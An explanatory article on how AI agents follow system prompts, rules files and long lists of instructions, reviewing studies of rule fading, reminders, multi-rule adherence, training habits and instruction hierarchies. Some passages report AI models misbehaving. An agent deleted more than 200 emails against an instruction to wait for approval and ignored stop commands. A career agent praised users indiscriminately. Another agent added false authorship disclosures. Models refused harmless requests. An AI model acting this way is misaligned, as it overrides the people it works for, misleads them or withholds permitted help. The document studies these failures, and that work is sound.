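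A summary is much shorter than the text it replaces, so it omits most of the wording. Suppose a user types "wait for my approval before deleting anything", and the agent then reads several hundred emails. A summary that records which emails have been sorted would let the agent continue working, but it might leave out the request to wait or weaken it to "the user wants suggestions". The risk depends on where the instruction came from. Software can resend the system prompt with every request and reload a rules file from disk, but there may be no other copy of a sentence typed into the conversation.

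Compaction reportedly caused an accident in February 2026. Summer Yue, a director of AI alignment at Meta, had tested an agent called OpenClaw on a small practice inbox for weeks without trouble. According to TechRadar's *Enterprise AI governance cannot live in a prompt*, she then connected it to her main inbox and told it to suggest what to archive or delete, but to do nothing until she approved. It deleted and archived more than 200 emails. It ignored the stop commands she typed from her phone, and she had to run to her computer to end the process.

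According to TechRadar, the real inbox was so much larger than the practice one that it triggered compaction, and the software compressed the part of the context containing the instruction to wait. This explains why weeks of testing found nothing, since the practice inbox may never have filled the context window. The account is second-hand, though. Its author works for Kore.ai, which has an interest in selling businesses a more controlled kind of agent, and the article includes no record of what was in the context when the first email disappeared.

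Two details fit the explanation poorly. First, Yue's commands to stop were new messages, so the compression of older text cannot explain why the agent ignored them. The software may not have passed them to the model while it was busy, but that would be a separate fault. Second, when she asked afterwards whether the agent remembered her instruction, it said yes. This is weak evidence, because mentioning the instruction in the question could have prompted a yes. But if the instruction was still in the context, the agent deleted the emails despite it. A log of the context would show whether the instruction was still there.

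### A marker in every function

The most detailed evidence on rules that do reach the model comes from McMillan's *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (2026). McMillan ran 1,650 sessions of Claude Code, most of them with the model Claude Sonnet 4.6 and a small template for web applications. McMillan used a rules file to instruct the agent to begin every function it wrote or changed with the comment `// @tracked`, supposedly for an internal audit system. The comment doesn't affect the program and takes no skill to write. After each session, a script checked every new or changed function for it.

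The agent included the marker in none of 524 functions when it had no rules file, and in 67.7% of 529 functions when it had a 250-line file that gave the rule on its second line. The file therefore accounts for the whole of that rate, but the agent still missed nearly a third of the functions, even though the rule was about as simple as a rule can be.

McMillan then varied the file itself:

| What varied | Settings | Functions with the marker |
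|---|---|---|
| Length of the file | 25, 100, 250, 500 lines | 60.0%, 65.2%, 67.7%, 64.0% |
| Position of the rule | Line 2, 63, 128, 187, 250 | 67.7%, 63.2%, 64.0%, 64.0%, 61.8% |
| Number of files | One, two, four | 67.7%, 68.2%, 61.7% |
| Contradicting rule in another file | Absent, present | 63.7%, 64.1% |

None of these differences was detectable after correcting for the number of comparisons. For length and the contradicting rule, there is positive evidence that the effect is absent or very small. McMillan calculated Bayes factors and found that the data were about 10 times as likely if length had no effect as if it had one, and about 19 times as likely for the contradiction. There is no such evidence for position or number of files, where differences of up to about 6 points remain possible.

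Practical guides often advise developers to keep rules files short. Length made no visible difference within this range, but 500 lines is not enormous, and the result does not cover a file of 5,000. The finding on position is also a little surprising, because earlier question-answering experiments, which McMillan cites, found that models make the least use of information in the middle of a long context. A standing rule may behave differently from a fact the model has to look up, or the experiment may have been too small to detect a slight drop for rules in the middle.

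The coding task mattered much more than the layout of the file:

| Task | Functions per session | Functions with the marker | Change in odds per further function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add a health-check address | 1.0 | 82.6% | – |
| Build a button | 1.2 | 84.4% | – |
| Add user login | 16.0 | 72.7% | +0.5% (not detectable) |
| Rework an existing sidebar | 17.5 | 45.1% | −4.5% |
| Build an analytics page | 15.0 | 71.3% | −16.9% |

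The sidebar was the only task that mainly involved changing existing code, which may make a new convention harder to follow. But the tasks differed in many other ways, and McMillan declines to generalise from one comparison.

The last column concerns fading. In the main set of sessions, the odds that a function had the marker fell by about 5.6% with each further function the agent wrote. At that rate, a 70% chance of having the marker would fall to 57% ten functions later. McMillan noticed the pattern during the analysis and had not planned to test for it, so he presents it as exploratory and in need of replication.

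The decline was also uneven. Half the sessions with any omission had their first by the fourth function, and after a first omission the agent still marked 55.0% of functions. In the login task, the marking rate for component files fell from 90% among the first three functions to 55% in the middle of the session, then recovered to 84%. In the analytics task, the rate for components fell from 98% to 66% and then to 14%, while files for whole pages and layouts kept a high rate throughout. The agent decides what to write and in which order, so part of the average decline may come from the kind of code that tends to be written late. But that can't explain all of it, because the rate also fell steeply among components alone.

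For someone who needs every function marked, results for whole sessions are more relevant. Of the 1,150 sessions with a rules file in the main set, 394 had no omissions. McMillan's figures for the two short tasks imply that at least 378 of those were health-check or button sessions, which had only about one function each to mark, so at most 16 of the 690 longer sessions had the marker on every function.

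Failure to load the file is unlikely to explain many of the omissions. Claude Code reads the main rules file automatically. In the 112 sessions where the agent explicitly acknowledged the instruction, it still left the marker off 28% of the functions.

With the same file, the share of functions marked was 56.7% on a larger codebase and 54.9% with Claude Opus 4.6. The odds of marking a function fell over each session in both cases, as before. Opus 4.7 marked 82.0% of the functions it wrote, but it ran in a newer version of Claude Code with extra reasoning switched on, and in a quarter of its trials it asked a clarifying question and wrote no code. Every session ran from a single request with no further messages from the user, so the study doesn't cover long conversations or compaction.

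### Why a loaded rule might fade

A common explanation is based on *attention*, which is how a language model uses earlier tokens to compute the next one. The model gives each token in the context a relevance score, then uses softmax to convert the scores into weights that add up to 1, so each new token reduces the share left for the rule. Suppose a 50-token rule is in a context of 1,000 tokens, and each of its tokens scores 5 higher than the rest. The rule gets 89% of the weight. If the context grows to 50,000 tokens and the scores stay the same, its share falls to 13%. In 2024 Kenneth Li and colleagues gave attention decay as a likely reason why chatbots of the Llama 2 generation followed their system prompts less closely within eight rounds of conversation.

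The arithmetic is sound, but the scores need not stay the same. A model has many attention units, and training on long contexts can teach some of them to score instructions higher as the surrounding text grows. A small share of the weight may also be enough to produce the behaviour. McMillan's results give these objections limited support. Under simple dilution, extra lines in the rules file should have done some harm. He detected none, though 500 lines is short compared with the contexts usually used to study dilution. A steady loss of attention also does not explain the recovery in the login task.

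The agent's own output may also be part of the cause. Bigelow and colleagues found that examples in the context accumulate as evidence for a way of behaving, and each function without a marker is an example of code written without markers. On this view, one omission makes the next more likely. McMillan's data can't confirm this, because early omissions would also be followed by more if the session were going badly for some other reason. An experimenter could test it by inserting the missing markers during the session and checking whether the agent then marks later functions more often.

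Failures also cluster in conversations. Jia, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *One Battle After Another*, tested ten models with a simulated user who adds, changes and withdraws requirements, moves to new topics and returns to old ones. The conversation ends when the model fails three turns in a row. GPT-5 lasted 19.3 turns on average and met every requirement in 14.1 of them, while Mistral Large 3 lasted 7.9 turns and met every requirement in 3.9. After a failed turn, GPT-5 got the next one right only 29% of the time, compared with 73% of turns overall.

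The models had their steepest drops around turns 4 and 11. Conversation length may not be the only cause, because requirements also accumulate and change, and a difficult combination can carry over from one turn to the next. The design also affects any apparent recovery later on, because conversations that go badly end early, leaving only the more successful ones in the late turns. McMillan's sessions had no such cut-off, so the steady rate for page and layout files is better evidence that adherence can last through a session.

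### Reminders

Repeating the rule is the obvious remedy, and few experiments have tested it. Yang and colleagues tried two additions to the file that loads at the start of a session. One was a single sentence saying that AI-assisted contributions must comply with the project's policy. The other quoted the relevant rule in full. In a further condition, an agent that had finished its work and broken the rule received one message naming the rule and asking for a correction. These are the results for rules that require contributors to disclose the use of AI:

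| Model | No reminder | One sentence | Rule quoted | Corrected after feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 23% | 14% | 20% | 17 of 23 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 17% | 31% | 60% | 11 of 25 |
| GPT-5.5 | 40% | 60% | 76% | 18 of 19 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 37% | 37% | 77% | 18 of 19 |

With the single reminder sentence, the agent knew that a policy existed but had to find it, and disclosure rose in only two of the four models. DeepSeek's rate appeared to fall, but each percentage comes from about 30 runs, so the drop could easily be due to chance. Quoting the rule had a clear effect in three models, so much of the problem for those models was that the text had not been in the context. In their conclusion, Yang and colleagues list one reminder sentence among the measures that raise compliance to 77–100%, which overstates their results.

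Neither addition made much difference to whether agents followed rules about running checks, but feedback afterwards did. GPT-5.3-Codex had almost never run the checks unasked, yet it ran them in all 27 cases where it received the feedback message. Feedback was much less effective when the rule banned AI contributions altogether, and the agents withdrew their work in only 13 of 117 cases. Feedback also did not ensure that disclosures were true. GPT-5.3-Codex often added one that named another company's model as the author.

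The message after the fact had two advantages over a reminder at the start. It arrived when the agent could act on it immediately, and it came from a checker that had already identified which rule the agent had broken. The experiment can't separate the effects of these two advantages. It also doesn't show whether repeating a rule during a long session would prevent fading. McMillan recommends hooks that repeat the rule as the agent works, but did not test them. Dhuri (2026), in *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, planned to restate the rules at every step but never ran that part of the study.

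Reminders may also have side effects. An agent told that it must use its skills may open irrelevant ones. Lee and colleagues plan to measure this by giving agents increasingly forceful instructions, from "Use skills where relevant" to an order to use a named skill, with and without a suitable skill installed.

Developers don't need a reminder for a rule like McMillan's marker, because a short script can find the unmarked functions at the end of a session and send them back to the agent. Yue's instruction to wait for approval needs a check before each deletion, since a message afterwards comes too late.

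## Which instructions are followed, and how many at once

Nepal, Soh and colleagues (2027), in *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked*, distinguish two kinds of rule in system prompts generally. A *countable rule* sets a target that anyone can check from the output, such as a limit of two sentences per reply. McMillan's marker is another example, because a short script can find every function that lacks it. A *dispositional rule* describes a manner or a character, such as "challenge the user gently". Someone has to read the reply and judge it, because no script can find every reply that lacks a quality like warmth. Most frameworks contain both kinds. The retailer's "include the complaints number" is countable, and "keep a neutral tone" is dispositional.

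### An agent that seldom challenged anyone

Nepal and colleagues checked whether an agent followed its system prompts, using transcripts from a randomised trial of a career-reflection programme. Young adults in the United States spent four days answering questions about their goals, obstacles and next steps, some in a plain survey form and others in conversation with the agent, which ran on GPT-4o. The trial ran twice with the same model and activities, first with students and then with a national online sample. Between the two runs, the researchers rewrote the system prompt because the students had found the agent repetitive. The two studies produced 17,930 turns of conversation, and the agent wrote about half of them.

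The researchers coded each of the agent's turns for nine moves. "Validation" covered praise, approval and reassurance. "Challenge" meant a doubt, tension or counterpoint that the participant had not raised, so asking someone to say more about their own worry did not count. Two people independently coded the same 100 agent turns and 100 participant turns. The researchers then tested four language models on the turns where the two agreed, and chose two models to label the whole collection. GPT-5.6 Luna Pro labelled most moves, and Claude Sonnet 5 labelled challenge, which the other three models had identified poorly.

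The last column here converts the published rates to log-odds:

| Behaviour, as a share of agent turns | Rule in study 1 | Rule in study 2 | Study 1 | Study 2 | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At most two sentences | Keep it concise | One or two sentences | 24% | 72% | +2.1 |
| Validation | Only when it seems necessary | Not automatically | 84% | 52% | −1.6 |
| Advice | Offer suggestions | None | 20% | 8% | −1.1 |
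| Challenge | None | Ask gently challenging questions | 1.1% | 1.2% | +0.1 |
| Several questions at once | One question at a time | None | 39% | 42% | +0.1 |

The agent kept to the two-sentence cap in 72% of replies and stayed within three sentences in 92%. Adherence to the cap fell from 82% early in a session to 62% after the fifteenth turn. The agent carried out its scripted ending in 98% of sessions.

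The second prompt told the agent not to "automatically validate everything the user says", and the agent validated in 51.7% of its turns. This rate alone does not establish that it broke the rule, because it could have been validating selectively. Nepal and colleagues therefore checked whether the praise depended on what the participant had just said, and found that it barely did. The rate stayed between 48% and 57% whether people were exploring options, describing a hard day or typing a few words, and it reached 67% after they committed to something. The count of validation also includes brief openers such as "Great", and without them the agent validated in roughly a third of its turns.

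Challenges were rarer still, at 1.2% of turns. The prompt didn't ask for one in every turn, so a turn without a challenge isn't necessarily a failure. But there were only about 83 challenges in the second study's 457 sessions, and 55% of participants never received one. The closest thing to a baseline is the 1.1% rate under the first prompt, which had no rule about challenge, so the new instruction apparently had no effect.

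Nepal and colleagues conclude that the agent followed only rules it could be graded on, and none about how to behave. This is fair as a description of compliance, but it understates how much one dispositional rule may have changed. On the log-odds scale, validation fell by about three quarters as much as adherence to the sentence cap rose. It started from 84%, so even a large push left it at half. (The shorter replies of the second study also had less room for praise.)

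The agent also broke rules that could be checked by counting. It asked several questions at once in 39% of turns when the prompt forbade this, and in 42% when the prompt had no such rule. The prompt that forbade this also required at least fifteen responses from the participant per session, but only 7% of sessions reached that number.

The main weakness of the comparison is that the prompt and the participants changed together, so the change in log-odds cannot be attributed to the prompt alone. The study also covers only one model, as deployed in 2025, on one topic. The two human coders disagreed about whether about seven of the 100 agent turns were challenges, which is more turns than they both marked as challenges, and the test of the labelling models excluded the disputed turns. A broader definition of a challenge could raise the rate several times over, although challenges would still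 be uncommon. The audit also does not show why the agent praised so much, though agreeableness acquired in training is one possible cause.

Following an instruction can also do harm. In the trial, people who talked to the agent ended slightly less committed to their career plans, and more doubtful, than people who filled in the form. Nepal and colleagues found that only one of the behaviours they examined, repeatedly asking people to decide, was reliably linked to this doubt. The script told the agent to obtain those decisions. The link is one correlation out of 32 tests on 107 people, and the agent made more requests to hesitant participants, so their hesitation may explain part of it.

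### What benchmarks of checkable rules leave out

Developers often use a model's score on a *benchmark*, a fixed set of test tasks with a scoring method, to judge how well it follows instructions. IFEval, a widely used benchmark from 2023, includes only instructions that software can verify. Nepal and colleagues point out that it deliberately excludes instructions such as writing in a funny tone, because they have no clear automatic standard.

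This choice makes scores reproducible, but it can make adherence to a framework about character look better than it is. Suppose a model follows a framework's five countable rules 90% of the time and its five dispositional rules 10% of the time. A benchmark that tests only the countable rules would give a score of 90%, while average adherence to the whole framework is 50%. Nepal and colleagues suggest that the gap could persist in newer models, because training also rewards what can be scored. Their data don't test this, and they leave open whether any wording would get a current model to challenge people. They knew of no earlier field study comparing a deployed agent's transcripts with its own system prompt.

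Using a model as the judge would let the score cover dispositional rules, but the judge may be too lenient. *When Instructions Multiply* (Harada, Yamazaki and colleagues, 2025) compared a GPT-4o judge with exact software checks on prompts with five countable rules. The judge passed 81.5% of replies as meeting every rule, while the software passed 57.4%.

Recent models still have trouble with countable rules. *Why Does Structured Output Fail?* (Verma, 2026) tested nine models in August 2026, including Claude Opus 4.8 and three versions of GPT-5.6. The system prompt asked for data in JSON, a standard format that software can read, and limited the length and form of each entry. Software checked every reply and sent failures back with an error message, up to three times. Of 3,997 attempts, 1,126 (28%) failed. That figure includes retries, and struggling models made more of them, so it is not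 the failure rate for first replies. The prompt also omitted one of the rules being checked, which appeared only in the error message.

The models differed greatly in how many attempts they needed. Each run had three steps, and on one set of questions Opus 4.8 averaged 3.04 attempts per run, so it almost never failed, while Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged 7.96. The most common fault was wrapping the data in formatting marks although the prompt asked for JSON only. When Verma removed the marks, only 48% of those replies passed, because the rest also broke another rule, usually a length limit.

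### Average adherence, perfect adherence and the product rule

Verma's replies had to meet several rules at once, and there are two ways to score such a reply. Harada and colleagues define both. Take *m* replies with *n* rules each, and let *s*ᵢⱼ be 1 if reply *i* meets rule *j* and 0 if it doesn't. Then

$$\text{average adherence}=\frac{1}{mn}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\sum_{j=1}^{n}s_{ij}\qquad\qquad \text{perfect adherence}=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\prod_{j=1}^{n}s_{ij}$$

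The product is 1 only if the reply meets every rule, so a single miss makes it 0.

Suppose the retailer has ten rules and collects 100 replies. If every reply breaks exactly one rule, average adherence is 90% and perfect adherence is zero. If ten replies break all the rules and the other 90 break none, both figures are 90%. The average is useful when following some of the rules still helps, as with a list of style preferences, while perfect adherence matters when breaking one rule makes the whole reply unusable, as with data that another program has to read.

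One can calculate perfect adherence from the reliability of the individual rules by multiplying. For rules *R*₁ to *R*ₙ, probability theory gives

$$P(\text{all met})=P(R_1)\times P(R_2\mid R_1)\times\cdots\times P(R_N\mid R_1,\ldots,R_{N-1})$$

where each factor is the chance of meeting one more rule, given that the reply meets all the earlier ones. If the rules are independent, meeting the earlier ones makes no difference to the next. If each also has the same probability *p*, the whole expression becomes *p*ᴺ:

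| Chance of meeting each rule | 5 rules | 10 rules | 20 rules | 80 rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 59% | 35% | 12% | 0.02% |
| 95% | 77% | 60% | 36% | 1.7% |
| 99% | 95% | 90% | 82% | 45% |
| 99.9% | 99.5% | 99% | 98% | 92% |

A developer who tests rules one at a time would probably be satisfied if the model followed each one 95% of the time. With 80 such rules in the prompt, however, fewer than 2 replies in 100 would follow them all, and even at 99% reliability per rule, only 45 in 100 would. For 95% of replies to follow every rule, the model could break each rule only about once in 1,600 replies.

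### When rules fail together

Real rules are not independent, and correlated failures can greatly change how many replies follow every rule. If a model follows each of 80 rules 99% of the time, its average adherence is 99%, but the share of perfect replies can be anywhere from 20% to 99%. It is 99% if all the failures fall in the same replies, and 20% if no two failures share a reply, because 80 rules that each fail 1% of the time then spoil 80% of replies. The product rule, which assumes independence, gives 45%.

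One fault can make a model fail several requirements at once. *Instruction Capacity* (2026) describes an extreme case, in which GPT-4o mini had to make replacements in a text with numbered lines. In 995 of 2,958 requests, the model lost the structure of the text by skipping, merging or adding lines, or by stopping too soon. Every later replacement then counted as a failure, whichever rule it was meant to follow. Counting these as dozens of separate failures would be misleading, because fixing the lost structure would remove them all.

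Vasileva (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, gave 15 models prompts with between 1 and 12 countable rules. Llama 3.1 405B met 46.4% of all the rules it received and Gemini 3.1 Pro met 42.1%. Yet Gemini met every rule in 39.4% of its replies, and Llama in only 12.4%. Vasileva attributes such differences to how strongly each model's failures are correlated. Gemini often left out the tags meant to mark its final answer, and its working notes may then have ended up in the scored text and broken many rules at once. (The comparison is approximate, because prompts with many rules weigh more heavily in the average score than in the perfect one.)

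Within a single model, failures on different rules were mostly only weakly correlated. Vasileva measured this with a coefficient that is 0 when failures are unrelated and 1 when they always coincide, and the mean was 0.067. The pooled results still depart widely from the product rule, even though correlations this small seem to support it. With eight rules, the models met each rule 40.7% of the time on average. The product rule therefore predicts 0.08% perfect replies, but the observed figure was 5.7%, about 75 times higher.

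Most of that gap probably comes from pooling very unequal models. If one model follows each of eight rules 95% of the time and another only 5% of the time, their average is 50%, and multiplying that average across the eight rules gives a predicted rate of perfect replies of 0.4% (0.5⁸). But the better model gives perfect replies 66% of the time, so the actual rate across both models is 33%. A retailer who pooled easy and difficult customers and multiplied the average in the same way would also greatly underestimate how often replies were perfect.

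Correlation can also reduce compliance, when meeting one rule prevents the model from meeting another. In *Instruction Stacking Collapse*, Anand and Chattaraj (2026) combined up to 20 rules at random from a pool of 22. In one reply, GPT-5-mini obeyed the rule to output valid JSON and so broke four others, including rules requiring a heading and all-lowercase text. Of the 231 pairs of rules, 15 logically could not both be satisfied. Anand and Chattaraj report that about 12% of the remaining pairs failed together more often than the product rule predicts, though that figure is just above their confidence interval of 4.6% to 11.6%.

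As the number of rules rose from one to 20, average adherence in the main test fell from about 96% to 60% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 43% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 20% for GPT-5-mini. Part of the drop comes from rules that contradict each other. A random draw of 20 of the 22 rules includes the JSON rule 91% of the time, along with about eight of the nine rules incompatible with it. A model that follows the JSON rule can then meet at most about 60% of its instructions. Real system prompts also contain contradictions, but seldom this many.

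### From seven rules to five thousand

Eliav (2026), in *Prompt Design at Scale*, measured perfect adherence with longer lists. The preprint has not been through peer review. Five models wrote a short essay under 10 to 160 rules. Five of the rules were always present: a range for the word count, an exact number of paragraphs, a required first word, a required closing sentence and no exclamation marks. All the others required or banned particular words. Each percentage comes from 160 replies:

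| Model | 10 rules | 20 rules | 40 rules | 80 rules | 120 rules | 160 rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.8% | 75.0% | 23.8% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini Flash | 91.9% | 82.5% | 31.2% | 1.9% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku | 85.0% | 59.4% | 11.9% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen 35B | 72.5% | 45.0% | 10.0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen 27B | 58.8% | 35.0% | 9.4% | 0.6% | 0% | 0% |

Four of the 800 replies with 80 rules were perfect, and none of those with 120 or 160 were. Eliav loosely summarises this as a collapse to zero by 80 rules.

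The fall is much steeper than multiplication alone would produce. Sonnet 5's 93.8% with ten rules corresponds to 99.4% per rule. At that rate, about 77% of its replies would have been perfect with 40 rules and 60% with 80. The actual figures were 24% and 0%, so each rule must have become harder to follow as the list grew. One possible reason is that an essay of fixed length has to include or avoid dozens of specific words. Vasileva found a similar decline with different rules. Across all 15 models, the average chance of meeting a rule fell by about 8% of its value with each rule added.

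Eliav also tested moving the rules from the system prompt to the user's message. With 160 rules, the move raised average adherence by 6.6 percentage points for Claude Haiku and 5.1 for Qwen 35B, lowered it by 8.7 for Gemini Flash and 1.8 for Qwen 27B, and made no detectable difference for Sonnet 5. A developer therefore can't infer the better position for one model from results with another. No reply followed all 160 rules in either position.

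No layout was reliably best either. In most models, Markdown headings and bullets did about as well as plain text. The notable exception was Gemini Flash, whose average adherence with 40 rules was 18.1 points lower when the rules were written as flowing prose rather than plain text. In many of the failed cases, its reply contained no essay, only a fragment of what looked like its internal checking of the rules.

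Results look far better when measured by the average share of instructions followed. In *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?*, Jaroslawicz, Whiting and colleagues (2025) asked 20 models for a business report containing between 10 and 500 specified words. At 500 words, the best model included 68% of them. The two strongest models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3, stayed near perfect up to 150 words or more and then declined. Others declined steadily from the start, and the weakest dropped quickly before levelling off at 7 to 15%. At around 150 to 200 words, most models were also more likely to include words from early in the list, but this difference faded once they were missing words throughout the list.

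These findings are consistent with Eliav's. "Near perfect" refers to the average, and if a model followed each of 150 independent rules 99% of the time, only 22% of its reports would follow all of them. Jaroslawicz and colleagues also used a single, easy kind of rule and set no limit on length or the number of paragraphs.

The 2025 figures are already out of date. Arize's *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions in one year* describes a rerun with 2026 models, which reached 100% on the original 500 words, so Arize built a list of 10,000. GPT-5.5 stayed at 99% up to 5,000 words, apart from one dip. Arize sells software for monitoring AI agents and has so far published these results only as a blog post, not as a full paper. A score of 99% on 5,000 words still means about 50 missing words per report, so probably very few of those reports were complete.

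In Vasileva's test, the same GPT-5.5 was the strongest of the 15 models, but once there were seven rules it met all the rules together less than half the time. How well models follow a rule depends mainly on the kind of rule. One of her sample prompts asks for an essay on renewable energy without the letter "e", in exactly three paragraphs of at least two sentences each, using no word longer than eight letters and including "solar", "carbon" and "wind". A model meets a keyword rule as soon as it writes the word, but it can still use a banned letter or miss an exact word count in the last sentence. In Vasileva's data, structural rules lost about twice as much of their initial pass rate with each added rule as rules about words did. Models often came close, for example writing 48 words when the target was 50, which suggests that they understood the rule but failed to keep to it.

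Seven is not a general limit, because few businesses would ask a model to avoid the letter "e", and 5,000 is not a general limit either. *AGENTIF (2025)*, a benchmark of instructions for agents, is closer to ordinary use. It also finds that models generally perform worse as instructions get longer or contain more constraints, and that they rarely follow very long instructions perfectly.

A developer can instead estimate the decline for a particular prompt. Harada and colleagues tested ten models with up to ten compatible rules and fitted a simple statistical curve to the results. When fitted only to prompts with up to nine rules, the curve predicted how often models would follow all ten rules with an average error of about 3 percentage points. About 500 test replies were enough for a usable estimate. But this prediction went only one rule beyond the data, and Eliav's Sonnet 5 results between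 10 and 20 rules give little indication of the results at 80.

### What helps with a long list

Vasileva found that asking the model to plan before writing had no effect on the number of rules it could handle. Letting it correct its own reply, or taking the best of five attempts, raised that number by only one or two. Anand and Chattaraj had Claude Sonnet 4.6 rewrite the list of rules, grouping related ones, merging duplicates and stating which should take priority in a conflict. With 8 to 20 rules, this raised average adherence by 11 percentage points for GPT-5-mini and 3.3 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, but made no reliable difference for Sonnet itself. GPT-5-mini still broke about two thirds of the rules when given 20.

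Nepal and colleagues recommend replacing dispositional rules with countable ones. For example, "Do not be overly agreeable" becomes at most one praising phrase per reply, and none in a reply that asks for a decision. They doubt that wording will help get the agent to challenge participants, so they suggest using a second model only to produce one counterpoint per session. They haven't tested either idea, and they promise only that somebody will notice when the agent breaks the new rules, not that it will follow them more often. The substitutes also lengthen the list of rules, and an agent can keep to one praising phrase per reply and still be overly agreeable, for example by telling every participant that their plan is excellent.

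## What competes with the framework

A rule in the context is only one influence on the reply, even when the model could easily follow it. The retailer's rule against promising refunds has to outweigh the model's trained tendency to please and the pressure from a customer who badly wants the money. There may also be a rule about settling complaints quickly, and late in a conversation the model's own earlier replies also affect what it says. Each influence adds to or subtracts from the log-odds of a promise, and the developer who writes the refund rule controls only one term in that sum.

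### Habits from training

When asked "Is 5+8=13?", Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model from 2025, replies that this is incorrect and that the correct answer is 5+8=13. *Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi and colleagues, 2026) attributes mistakes like this to the way companies assemble training data. The data comes in separate collections, or chunks, each meant to teach one behaviour, such as writing code or correcting false claims. Each chunk also has accidental features, and the model can learn to respond to those instead.

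Murray and colleagues traced several such habits in Tülu 3, an open model whose developers have released its training data. The word "elucidate" appears about 2,000 times in that data, with 85% of the uses in a single coding collection, and Tülu 3 sometimes answers formally worded requests with unrequested code. About 250 other examples reject a false claim about an invention, such as James Watt inventing the airplane. The trained model also rejected the true claim that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod when a question had the same form. The researchers then trained new versions with fewer of these examples, or with extra examples about true inventions. Either change reduced the false denials, which is good evidence that the data caused them.

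A developer could hardly guess what triggers such a habit. Murray and colleagues asked Haiku whether 2+5=7 in dozens of wordings, 20 times each. It wrongly answered no every time to "Is 2+5=7?" and "Is it correct that 2+5=7?", but never to "Is it true that 2+5=7?" or "Is (2+5)=7?". Other wordings fell in between, with wrong answers 20% of the time for "Will 2+5=7?" and 65% for "Is two+5=7?". A test with a single wording could therefore have given almost any failure rate.

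To find more habits, they built an automatic search. One model writes prompts that combine features such as formal vocabulary or a mention of money, and another scores how badly the replies fail. The search then concentrates on the features with the highest scores. The table gives the share of the 75 prompts it finally selected that produced a clear failure, for the three Claude models without a system prompt:

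| Failure | Haiku 4.5 | Sonnet 4.5 | Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing a harmless request | 100% | 100% | 1% |
| Wrongly contradicting the user | 52% | 39% | 9% |
| Ignoring distress or other needs | 12% | 91% | 39% |
| Unneeded code | 28% | 15% | 32% |
| Unneeded mathematics | 0% | 0% | 0% |

These rates come from a search for failures, so they don't measure how often the models fail in ordinary use. The 100% for Haiku means that the search could fill its whole list with harmless requests that Haiku refused. Most harmless requests presumably get an answer. But the failures didn't depend on one exact wording. Murray and colleagues reworded the top prompts in 20 ways, drew 100 replies to each version, and generally still found average failure rates in the tens of per cent.

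They then repeated the search and the rewording test with Anthropic's published system prompts for its Claude models, which describe the intended behaviour at length. The failures became much rarer and harder to reproduce, but some remained.

The published prompts may have helped because they describe the right behaviour, or almost any text might have helped because the model learned these habits from short questions with nothing in front of them. An experiment with Tülu 3 supports the second explanation. Murray and colleagues put sample exchanges before the questions about inventions. Samples in which the assistant accepted true claims reduced the false denials most, but samples on unrelated subjects reduced them too. Even with ten samples in which the assistant denied a claim, the model denied true inventions less often than with no samples. If samples only added evidence for the behaviour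 they show, those ten should have made denials more common. So part of a long system prompt's effect on a trained habit may not depend on its content, and only a neutral control could show how large that part is.

Using a larger model does not reliably remove the problem. The habits Murray and colleagues compared were present in all three sizes of Tülu 3, which range from 8 billion to 405 billion weights. Later rounds of training strengthened some habits and weakened others, and the researchers could not predict which. They searched only single replies, so their results do not show what happens to these habits in a long conversation.

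### What the user asks for

A user's request can compete with the framework even when the user isn't trying to break any rules. The person who asked a sales-email assistant to write to Tim Cook about a subscription only wanted help and didn't mention the assistant's instructions.

Model developers deal with such conflicts by training models to follow an *instruction hierarchy*, a ranking of the sources of text in the context. The system prompt ranks above the user's messages, which rank above the results of tools, such as the text of a web page. The ranking matters only when instructions conflict. If a customer asks for a reply in French and the system prompt has no rule about language, the assistant should write in French. If the customer asks it to forget the rule about refunds, it should decline. Wallace and colleagues trained models on such a hierarchy in 2024, using example replies and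 human feedback. According to Mu and colleagues, Wallace's group gave little information about its data and models.

Mu and colleagues built their own data to train models to rank instructions. They collected 1,850 system prompts from real custom assistants and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet list the guardrails in each. The same model then wrote some user messages that fit all the guardrails and others that conflict with at least one. For Carlos, the duck who may only quack, a fitting message asks for his name and a conflicting one commands him to speak English. Further training on such data made models follow their system prompts considerably better. So did *classifier-free guidance*, a method that compares the model's token scores with and without part of the context and exaggerates the difference. Mu and colleagues still conclude that current techniques do not make system prompts robust.

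Their tests used 14 system prompts kept out of the training data. In 239 handwritten cases, the user's message either fits the guardrails or conflicts with them, without any of the tricks that attackers use. Another 504 cases contain no direct challenge to the rules, but the conversation includes 5, 10 or 20 examples of an unrelated task, such as translation, before the test. If examples accumulate as evidence, as Bigelow and colleagues found for personas, twenty translations are a strong reason to expect another, whatever the system prompt requires. GPT-4o judged the replies and agreed with the researchers' own labels on 94% of a sample of 134, so a difference of a few points between two models may come from errors in the judging.

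Giving an instruction a higher rank does not guarantee that a model follows it more reliably. Mu and colleagues moved the checkable instructions in the IFEval benchmark from the user's message to the system prompt and left the task in the user's message. Models that followed the instructions well in the user's message did not always follow them in the system prompt, even though the instructions did not conflict with the task.

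Some failures that look like a user overriding the developer may instead happen because the system prompt contains too many rules. In another test, Mu and colleagues took the system prompt of an adventure game and added between 1 and 20 rules of the form "if the player does this, output that text". None of the players' messages conflicted with the rules. Five models, including the reasoning models o3-mini and DeepSeek R1, followed a few rules reasonably well, but their pass rates approached zero as the number of rules rose. A developer who sees a guardrail fail in a long system prompt should test it alone, with the same user message, before blaming the user's request.

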